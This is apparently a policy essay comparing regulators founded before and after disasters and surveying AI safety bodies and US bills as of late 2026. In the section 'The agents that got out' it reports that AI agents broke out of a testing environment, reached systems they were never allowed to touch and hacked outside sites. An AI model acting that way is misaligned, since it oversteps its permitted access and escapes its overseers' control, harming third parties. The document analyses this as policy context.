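Romano thinks crisis laws are too hard to undo, and Coffee thinks they are too easy to weaken. Each has examples, and a single law can include some parts that last and others that should not. The Banking Act of 1933, a crisis law, contained the separation of commercial and investment banking that Romano criticises, but it also created federal deposit insurance. About 4,000 American banks failed in 1933, and only nine insured banks failed in 1934. The government had closed many weak banks in the meantime, which explains part of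 the drop, but few people now think deposit insurance was a mistake.

### Slower reforms

In *Recalibrating risk*, the final chapter of *Policy Shock*, a book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) ask how regulation changes after a crisis rather than whether it does. They do not claim that every crisis brings reform, and mention mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible exceptions. Some reforms happen without a crisis, such as the 1990 American programme against acid rain. According to the publisher's description of the book, responses range from cosmetic gestures that hide inaction to tighter standards and reorganised institutions.

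In an earlier talk, *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, Balleisen (2014) listed what makes a reform more than cosmetic. It helps if the government had already worked on stalled reforms, if the story has clear villains and victims, and if people think the same thing could happen to them. Several crises in a row also help, partly because they give officials time to refine their ideas. Reform often takes a decade or more. Balleisen was unsure about Deepwater Horizon, where the change may have been mostly cosmetic even though it included a new offshore regulator.

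The US Congress argued over liability for oil spills from 1975 until it passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The act settled that dispute and phased out single-hull tankers, and the amount of oil spilled in American waters fell substantially.

After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 men, Britain waited for a two-year inquiry before changing how it regulated offshore safety. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. It moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. Operators then had to submit a "safety case", a written argument that they had found the main hazards on a platform and controlled them.

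A government can open an inquiry after a disaster instead of legislating in the first few weeks, but public attention may fade during the inquiry. Balleisen suggests permanent independent investigators, like those that examine American plane crashes, as one way to work out what happened.

### Learning, or appearing to learn

Thomas Birkland's test is stricter. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland distinguishes a change in policy from learning, since a government can change its policy after a disaster without having understood the disaster. Birkland, in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, sorts official responses into five patterns:

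- Congress changes the law at once without studying the event, as it did with the Patriot Act after September 11.
- Officials publish a report that states the obvious or protects them. Birkland's example is the White House report on Hurricane Katrina.
- An investigation and a reform both happen but have little to do with each other. The Department of Homeland Security was launched two days before the commission on the September 11 attacks was established.
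- A careful investigation leads to no change, as with some plane crashes.
- A careful investigation leads to a sensible reform. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA began inspecting heat shields much more closely and worked to prevent the falling foam that had damaged the wing.

Birkland thinks the last pattern is rare, and calls reports written mainly for show "fantasy learning documents".

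Birkland blames the new Department of Homeland Security for making the country worse at handling natural disasters. The department absorbed FEMA and moved its preparedness work elsewhere. Congress returned that work to FEMA in 2006, after Katrina. But Birkland also shows that FEMA was already in decline. Before the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration had dropped the agency's main programme for helping towns limit disaster damage. Katrina might have overwhelmed the older FEMA too.

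Judging whether a government has learned from a disaster requires deciding what the right lesson was, and people disagree about that. Still, in the successful example, an existing agency corrected its own practice after an independent inquiry. The worst examples came from the White House and Congress, which created or rearranged powers while the public was frightened. This is a reason to have a competent agency in place before a disaster.

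### The man with the red flag

Opponents of early regulation often cite Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865. It required each self-propelled road vehicle to have a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. The speed limit was four miles per hour on open roads and two in towns. Parliament had steam engines of up to fourteen tons in mind, but the law also covered the much lighter petrol cars that appeared in the 1880s. In 1896 Parliament exempted light vehicles from the rules on crews and walkers and raised their speed limit to fourteen miles per hour.

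The usual claim is that Britain lost its lead in making cars because of thirty years of this law. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the Washington University Law Review, repeats the claim and treats the law as a warning about AI. But it concedes in a footnote that proving the claim is beyond its scope, and that its argument requires only that people believed it.

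The claim is at best partly true. Carl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler built their first cars in Germany in the mid-1880s, so for its first twenty years the law could have held back only steam vehicles. Over the next ten years it probably delayed a home market for cars while French and German makers gained experience. But the United States had no such national law, and American makers also trailed the French until about 1904. The British industry also recovered, producing more vehicles than Germany by 1913 and overtaking France in the 1930s to become the largest in Europe.

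The Act is also a poor example of regulation before harm. In 1834 a steam carriage running between Glasgow and Paisley exploded and killed several people. When the House of Commons debated the bill in April 1865, the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, said road engines had already caused fatal accidents. Horse-carriage operators and railway companies had also lobbied for the restrictions, so safety was not the only motive. Their lobbying fits Stigler's account of industries using the law against new competitors.

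Members were guessing about the details. They proposed that the man walk at least a hundred yards ahead, at most a hundred, at least sixty, at most sixty, or directly in front. One member, Ayrton, thought ten miles per hour would be better in London than two, because slow engines would block traffic.

The Act probably did more damage by creating no regulator than by being passed so early. Parliament had written its guesses into a statute, so only Parliament could correct them. In 1878 it dropped the flag requirement, but someone still had to walk in front of the vehicle. A regulator with the power to change speed limits could have set different limits for a one-ton car and a fourteen-ton engine as soon as the first cars arrived. The 1896 law let a government department make rules, and the department promptly cut the new speed limit to twelve miles per hour.

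Early regulators can overreach too, as Sweden's data board did when it required licences for harmless lists, but late regulation can be just as excessive. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors for long periods and electricity prices rose. The economist Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that about 4,500 people died because the higher prices led them to heat their homes less, many more than the radiation is likely to kill.

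### What makes first laws fail

The law review note argues more broadly that laws on new technologies succeed only if they draw on technical expertise, put one body in charge and can adapt. Its main evidence is the steamboat laws. It blames the failures of the early laws on the vague wording of the 1838 law, which required "suitable" lifeboats, for example, and on the separate districts in the 1852 law. It holds that Congress solved the problem only when it created a central service in 1871.

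The note finds similar faults in the laws of 1906. The drug law did not cover cosmetics or medical devices, and the government had to prove that an added ingredient might make a food harmful. The large meat-packers first opposed federal inspection, then supported it to win back their customers, as long as taxpayers paid for the inspectors. Small firms had to follow the same rules with less money. According to the note, California's vetoed AI bill would have repeated several of these mistakes.

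Langlois and colleagues found a clear drop in steamboat explosions only after the more exact law of 1852, which is good evidence that vagueness made the earlier law less effective. But this result is a problem for the argument that central control matters, because the inspectors of 1852 had no central chief. Central control may still have helped later.

These failures also aren't evidence against acting before a disaster. Although these were the first laws in their fields, the 1838 law followed several catastrophes and the 1906 laws followed scandals. The cases show that legislators often get the first law wrong, whenever they pass it. Starting early at least lets them make some of their mistakes while the industry is small.

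The AEC better illustrates how regulating before harm occurs can go wrong. It let the reactor near Detroit go ahead before its safety questions were resolved, and it prepared for a different kind of accident from the one that happened at Three Mile Island.

### Starting with a weak agency

Supporters of early action can accept most of this and still argue for a small agency with a few experts, the right to collect information and perhaps some power to inspect. It could do little harm through ignorance because it could forbid very little. When an accident came, its staff would know the industry and have a draft law ready, and the legislature could strengthen the agency quickly.

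Some evidence supports the last step. The table compares how long Congress took to act after disasters when a federal regulator already existed and when none did.

| Disaster | Federal regulator or bureau | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen McGregor steamboat, 1830 | None | First steamboat safety law | 8 years |
| Sultana steamboat, 1865 | Steamboat inspectors | Central office | Almost 6 years |
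| Monongah mine, 1907 | None | Research bureau without power over mines | 2½ years |
| West Frankfort mine, 1951 | Bureau of Mines, able to inspect | Power to order miners out | 7 months |
| Stock-market crash, 1929 | None for securities | Securities and Exchange Commission | Almost 5 years |
| Jamaica ginger, 1930 | FDA | None | No law |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | FDA | Premarket approval | 8 months |

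When Congress decided to strengthen an existing regulator, the new powers usually came within a year, but where no regulator existed, they took years. After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission needed no new law for most of its reforms.

This support is weaker than it looks. Adding a clause to a law is easier than designing an agency, so some difference is inevitable. The cases are also famous, and the Sultana and Jamaica ginger disasters show that an existing agency may get no new powers for years.

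The Bureau of Mines did worst, though it began as almost exactly the kind of weak agency this argument recommends. It waited 42 years for the power to order miners out of dangerous mines, and many explosions happened in that time. One at Centralia, Illinois, killed 111 men in 1947, and Congress responded with a temporary safety code that nobody could enforce. Mine owners had strong allies, and the accidents did not weaken their influence enough for the bureau to get that power until 1952.

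A weak agency can also make the public think that someone is already in charge, as the 1906 drug law probably did. A weak agency seems most useful when its staff openly say what they cannot do, as the FDA did with its "Chamber of Horrors" exhibit four years before the elixir deaths got Congress to pay attention.

### Different dangers, different results

A simple comparison of safety records would not show whether early regulators work better than late ones. Legislators tend to act late on dangers that are common and politically hard to control, such as road crashes, so a late agency may start with a worse problem. An agency founded after a terrible year will probably see fewer accidents the next year whatever it does, because terrible years are unusual. And no one can count the catastrophes that an early regulator may have prevented.

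Comparing cases that involve the same hazard avoids some of these problems. Examples include thalidomide in Britain and the United States, and steamboats before and after 1852. Such comparisons are rare, and neither example includes both a regulator founded before any harm and one founded after a catastrophe.

Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail?* compares 144 federal agencies. According to a Cato Institute review, he averaged the government's ratings of their programmes into a score from 0 to 100. Regulators that also had other jobs scored 32 percent lower than other regulators. This suggests that an agency's duties affect its performance, which fits the history of the AEC. Someone could sort the same scores by whether each agency was created before or after a disaster, but the ratings relied heavily on targets set for each programme. A mine inspectorate could therefore score higher than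 a bank supervisor without having prevented more harm.

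## Which bodies for catastrophic AI risk exist without an AI catastrophe?

None of the existing government bodies for frontier AI followed an AI catastrophe. The first ones began much as the Bureau of Mines did, with staff but no authority over the industry. Britain and the United States set them up in 2023 to test models with the developers' consent. The European Union has since given an office legal power over models on its market, and three American states have passed laws that rely mainly on disclosure. Bills in Congress would create binding federal power, but none has become law.

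### Testing by consent

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the British government announced a taskforce on large AI models with £100 million of initial funding. ChatGPT had gained users faster than almost any earlier product, well-known researchers were warning that later systems might escape human control, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted Britain to lead on the subject. No accident had prompted the taskforce. That November, Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute and launched it at an international summit at Bletchley Park.

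The British government created the AI Safety Institute without legislation, so companies have no legal duty to show it anything. The leading developers still let it test their models, often before release. Its staff test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether users can get around the safeguards. They can report a bad result to the company and to ministers, but they cannot block the model's release. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 its ministers had not published a bill.

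On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (the arithmetic steps in training) and to share their safety test results. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris announced a weaker measure, a US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before and after release.

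President Trump ended the duty to report when he revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The institute remained, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main contact in government for testing. It has never had the power to forbid anything.

A president or secretary can rename, shrink or close a body that a predecessor set up alone. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the centre into law and authorise money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder to abolish.

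### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024, a few months before the EU's AI Act became law. The Commission's original proposal for the act, in April 2021, covered particular uses of AI, such as hiring software and medical devices, and had no rules for general-purpose models. The popularity of ChatGPT, rather than any deaths, led the European Parliament to insist on adding some. France, Germany and Italy argued in November 2023 that the companies should regulate themselves, and negotiators reached a compromise the next month.

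The act puts the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has it. That threshold is a tenth of the American one. These developers must look for serious risks and reduce them, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026.

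Since then the AI Office has been able to demand documents and test models itself. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are binding, so the office is a regulatory agency, founded in 2024 and given these powers in 2026.

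The power has limits. The act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so a model used only inside an American laboratory may fall outside it. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, and ordering a leading American model off the market would start a trade dispute. The office also both promotes and regulates AI, a mild version of the dual mandate that troubled the Atomic Energy Commission. Some of its staff work on research funding and on helping European firms adopt the technology.

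China has something closer to premarket approval. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, an existing agency, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. But the assessments deal mostly with political content and social order, so they are weak evidence that a government has acted against catastrophic risk.

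### Three states that chose disclosure

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The board would have updated the definition of the models that the law covered and written rules for auditors, but it could not have stopped a release. The bill itself would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state's attorney general would have enforced the ban in court.

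SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, has no such ban and uses existing offices. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, to the Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with wildfires and earthquakes. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

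New York's RAISE Act created an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. Large AI developers will have to file statements with the office and pay its costs, and it will be able to write rules and publish an annual report on the industry. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing, and the ban was dropped, so the office will not be able to order a developer to keep such a model off the market.

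Illinois enacted its own law in 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Legislators seem to have found disclosure requirements much easier to pass than a ban, perhaps because the large developers were already publishing their own frameworks.

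### What the federal bills would let an office forbid

Federal proposals for an AI regulator predate the incidents of 2026. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced a bill to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The sponsors were worried about biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. The bill covered frontier models, the advanced chips used to train them and the cloud companies that rent out those chips. Developers would have had to submit their models for review before release, and the office could have blocked any with inadequate safeguards. The bill expired with that Congress a few weeks later.

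In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, which would create a testing programme for advanced AI models in the Department of Energy. Anyone who released an advanced model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The programme could block a developer that refused testing, but not a model because of its test results. The bill would instead require the Secretary of Energy to send Congress a plan for permanent regulation within about a year.

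The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most detailed proposal. It grew out of a draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated in early June. That draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and one safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

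The bill sorts developers by size, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains:

- Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on its abilities and risks when releasing it.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit.
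- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed "independent verification organisation". This is a private body that judges whether the benefits of the developer's models outweigh their catastrophic risks.

If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so deliberately would be a crime.

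This power could stop a dangerous activity, but unlike premarket approval, it would let a developer proceed until the government made its case. The new regulator, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write rules, license verifiers and receive reports, but the Secretary of Commerce would decide on the orders. A secretary who saw AI mainly as an export industry might never issue one.

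The bill could also take powers away. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency orders. States could not impose new duties on developers in the areas the bill covers, and the summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind it targets. According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so the law would not cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power. The bill provides no money for the office, although the June draft authorised $100 million a year for the existing testing centre.

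On November 19, 2026, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that includes an Office of AI Security. The full text had not yet been released, Targeted News Service reported. On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline has no legal clauses, so it is too early to say what an office under that act could forbid.

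### The agents that got out

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. That week, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican from Indiana, said that one of the country's most advanced systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment, "reaching systems it was never supposed to touch". Representative Lori Trahan's office quoted her in its July announcement of the FRONTIER Act.

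More incidents followed over the summer. In a September letter, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had hacked into public websites and systems. All these descriptions come from politicians who wanted a law, and the two senators had been promoting their own bill for a year. As reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), their letter gave no damage estimate and mentioned no deaths. On this evidence, the incidents were warning shots, meaning harmful or alarming events that fall short of catastrophe but could prompt action.

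The July incident began during testing, and a rule that applies only when a company releases a model comes too late to prevent that kind of escape. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would also cover development and internal use. But they would work only if somebody outside the company knew about the danger in time, and an agent can probably act much faster than a verifier who has 72 hours to report.

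The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had a draft ready in June, so the July incident did not produce the bill, but it did change what members asked for. On July 23, the day the FRONTIER Act was introduced, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described another House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia pressed for a committee vote on the act in September, with new language on containment, which means keeping a model inside the systems where its developer intends it to run.

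### Two weeks in September

In the second week of September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that their companies' products might threaten human existence. Senators from both parties were already working on a safety bill. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) expected it as early as the following week. Negotiators wanted AI companies to owe the public a duty of care, which would make it easier to sue a careless developer. They also wanted the federal government to be able to block unsafe models, and the draft would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cited a Reuters story.

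In a letter that Axios published on September 15, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938, writing, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." The next day, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to act on "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). They noted that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills.

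Outside groups also wrote to the Senate that day, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). They asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. They also wanted states to keep the right to go further, which both the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft would have limited. The signatories went beyond AI safety organisations and included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

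House Speaker Mike Johnson and President Trump, who controlled the timetable, did not share the alarm. Johnson said on September 13 that Congress should not "smother American innovation" with burdensome rules, and he signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November elections. The next day, Trump wrote on social media that AI taking over the world, "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and he called data centres the greatest engine of economic development in history.

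Trump had a point about the companies, since industries rarely ask for rules that would hurt them. But the warnings that month came from individual employees, whose jobs and shares would lose value if regulation hurt their employers. That makes the warnings more credible than an ordinary lobbying campaign, though they could still be wrong.

The House left without voting. The Senate needs 60 votes to pass most bills, and its negotiators had not produced a law by early December.

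### An accord in place of a law

On September 29 Trump hosted the heads of the main AI companies at the White House, where Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a safety accord. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the event. But the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

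The president signed a safety agreement about two weeks after calling the danger a hoax. The agreement may have been meant to head off a law, or the companies may have wanted it for their reputations; both explanations would fit what happened.

On October 4 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal*, 2026). Trump did not say what powers the force would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Its members can use the powers of their own agencies, which are considerable at the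 Federal Trade Commission, but the force itself looks like a committee.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the force met the six companies and the White House published a timetable (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

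These commitments resemble parts of the FRONTIER Act without the enforcement. Under the bill, a government-licensed verifier would have to report an imminent danger to an official who could stop the model, whereas under the accord the company hires the auditor and the pledges remain voluntary. The accord's advantage is that, if the companies keep to the dates, auditors will be at work before Congress could plausibly pass a bill and the Commerce Department could write rules under it.

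### Who can do what in December 2026

| Body | Created | Staff or money | What prompted it | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | November 2023 | Over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year (2025) | ChatGPT and expert warnings | None, tests by consent |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | November 2023 | Up to $10 million from Congress in its first year | ChatGPT and expert warnings | None, tests by consent |
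| AI Office (EU) | Early 2024 | Over 125 staff (2025) | A planned law on AI, widened after ChatGPT | Can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| Office in the Department of Financial Services (New York) | Law signed December 2025, in force January 2027 | Charges on large developers | Concern about future catastrophes | Rules and reports, but no power to stop a release |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | October 2026 | Four senior officials from other agencies | The accord and the administration's AI policy | None announced |

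California and Illinois are missing from the table because their laws assigned the work to existing offices. The British and American institutes appeared within a year of ChatGPT's release because ministers and officials could set them up without a vote and companies had little to lose from them. Europe took longer to get binding power, even though its bill was under way before the technology that changed the bill arrived.

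The US testing centre is three years old, and the first Senate bill for a safety review office is two years old. The only federal duty on frontier developers, to report their training runs and test results, lasted less than fifteen months. The summer's incidents may or may not count as a focusing event in the historical sense. By early December 2026 they had led to many letters, several bills and a voluntary accord, but no federal law, and Congress had not given any official the job of stopping a dangerous model.

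## Do the precedents predict an AI agency before or after a disaster?

There has been no AI catastrophe, but the European Union already has a regulator, the AI Office, which has been able to have a dangerous model withdrawn since August 2026. It is unclear whether the United States, home to most of the leading developers, will give a federal body similar power before a catastrophe. Past regulators split almost evenly between those created before a disaster and those created after, but the split depends so much on which cases one counts that it is little help in estimating the odds for AI.

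### Counting the cases

The table sorts 26 of the bodies described so far according to what had happened before a government founded them, and again according to what had happened before they gained binding power. It leaves out the AI bodies, agencies such as FEMA that mainly do something other than regulate, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects governments. A body that took over an older regulator's work counts as new.

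| Timing class | By founding date | By date of binding power |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm | 6: data protection in Hesse and Sweden, gene research committee (US), lunar quarantine (US), rocket launches (US), embryo research (Britain) | 5: Sweden's data board, lunar quarantine, rocket launches, embryo research, Atomic Energy Commission (1954) |
| After lesser harm | 7: vaccine licensing, FDA (1906), road safety, environment, workplace safety, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (all US), nuclear inspectorate (Britain) | 6: the same bodies without the FDA |
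| After a catastrophe at home | 11: steamboats, mines, Federal Reserve, securities, aviation, airport security, consumer finance, offshore drilling (all US), drugs and building safety (Britain), nuclear power (Japan) | 12: the same bodies and the FDA (1938) |
| After a catastrophe elsewhere | 2: Atomic Energy Commission (1946), Chemical Safety Board (US) | 0 |
| Never gained binding power | | 3: Hesse's commissioner, gene research committee, Chemical Safety Board |

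Governments founded 13 of the 26 bodies (50 percent) before any catastrophe from the activity in question. Of the 23 that gained binding power, 11 (48 percent) gained it before a catastrophe. The shares are close because only the Atomic Energy Commission and the FDA switch between the "before" and "after" groups when bodies are classified by the date they gained binding power instead of their founding date, and they switch in opposite directions. The totals don't show how long some bodies waited for binding power. The Bureau of Mines was founded after a catastrophe and gained binding power 42 years later.

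Small changes in the rules move the shares much more than the choice of date does.

| Change to the count | Founded before a catastrophe | Gained binding power before a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 26 (50%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Leave out four bodies that replaced older regulators | 12 of 22 (55%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| Count road deaths, pollution and work accidents as catastrophes | 10 of 26 (38%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
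| Leave out the six bodies founded before any harm | 7 of 20 (35%) | 7 of 19 (37%) |
| Count the slow harms as catastrophes and leave out those six | 4 of 20 (20%) | 4 of 19 (21%) |

It is reasonable to try leaving out those six, because they came from a deliberate search for regulators created before a disaster. A search only for regulators created in response to disasters would have found many more of that kind.

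### Why neither share is a probability

Even a perfect count of regulators can't show how often dangerous activities get a regulator before a disaster. Suppose that 100 dangerous activities exist. Twenty get a regulator before any disaster, 20 get one after a disaster, ten have a disaster and never get a regulator, and 50 have neither. Half of the 40 regulators came early, but only 20 of the 100 activities got a regulator before a disaster. The second figure is the relevant one for AI policy, but nobody has compiled the list of activities needed to calculate it. Jamaica ginger, Texas City and Covid-19 are real examples of disasters that didn't lead to a new regulator.

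The 26 bodies are also famous, and a disaster helps to make a regulator famous. Anderson-Samways and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly picked case studies for AI by intuition. Their own search ranked federal agencies on five measures, such as how many restrictions an agency's rules contain and how heavily it has fined large companies. Half of the 16 agencies in their top group are in the count above, if the Coast Guard stands in for the steamboat inspectors. Of the missing eight, Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Federal Housing Finance Agency during financial crises, but it created the Federal Communications Commission without any disaster. The researchers also tried to measure how far each agency deals with rare and extreme dangers, which matters most for catastrophic AI risk, but they dropped that measure because the results were not valid.

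Finally, many of the regulators do not fit neatly into the "before" or "after" class, as the Windscale and steamboat cases showed. A regulator created after a catastrophe was also not necessarily created because of it.

It is more useful to ask how closely AI resembles the cases in which governments acted early.

### What favours an early AI regulator

Several heads of AI companies have asked for regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license the most capable systems and withdraw licences when necessary. The AI Now Institute, a research group, quotes his testimony in a survey of such proposals. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down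 Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

Baird (2026) argues in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that AI developers' alarm should end the debate about whether government needs to act, because industries do not usually lobby for their own regulation. But industries often lobby for regulation that they expect to help them, as food wholesalers, nuclear firms and rocket companies did. They much more rarely warn that their own products could cause a catastrophe, so that part of Baird's argument is stronger.

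The kind of body that developers want also matters. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that courts have tied FINRA's legitimacy to that supervision. An AI version of FINRA with no agency above it would resemble the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

British embryologists accepted strict licensing only after Parliament had nearly banned their work, and American AI developers may soon feel a similar pressure. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a bill, backed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, that would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The department would decide what counts as advanced AI, companies would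 need its permission to work on it, and the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. The bill has little chance of becoming law soon, but Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research also had little chance, and it still made licensing look moderate.

AI insiders have warned the public, as Paul Berg and other biologists did in 1974. But the biologists also stopped the experiments that worried them, while the AI companies have carried on, and their experts disagree about what the evidence means.

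AI has few leading firms, and Carpenter and Ezell (2024) suggest in *An FDA for AI?* that licensing works best in an industry with a few dominant companies. (Daniel Carpenter also wrote the history of the FDA discussed above.) They expected the rising cost of training to keep the number of frontier developers low, but noted that this could change with trends such as more efficient training methods and inexpensive modifications that make an existing model more capable.

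The government's security interest is already strong enough for officials to act without a new law. In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw its latest models temporarily after the Commerce Department invoked export controls, under a law written to keep technology from foreign countries. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations, Ramzanali and Lenhart report. These events could lead Congress to write proper rules for such orders, but they could also convince a president that no agency is needed.

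The United States has an AI testing centre with staff, contacts at AI companies and a few years of experience, and Congress has several draft bills. In 1938 and 1952, similar preparation let Congress strengthen an agency within months of a disaster, but did not lead it to do so beforehand.

### What stands in the way

The president is the biggest obstacle in the short run. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published a letter saying that they could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. That would be four short of the 60 votes most bills need. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, including 67 senators. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) concludes that only light rules can survive a presidential veto, and welcomes this.

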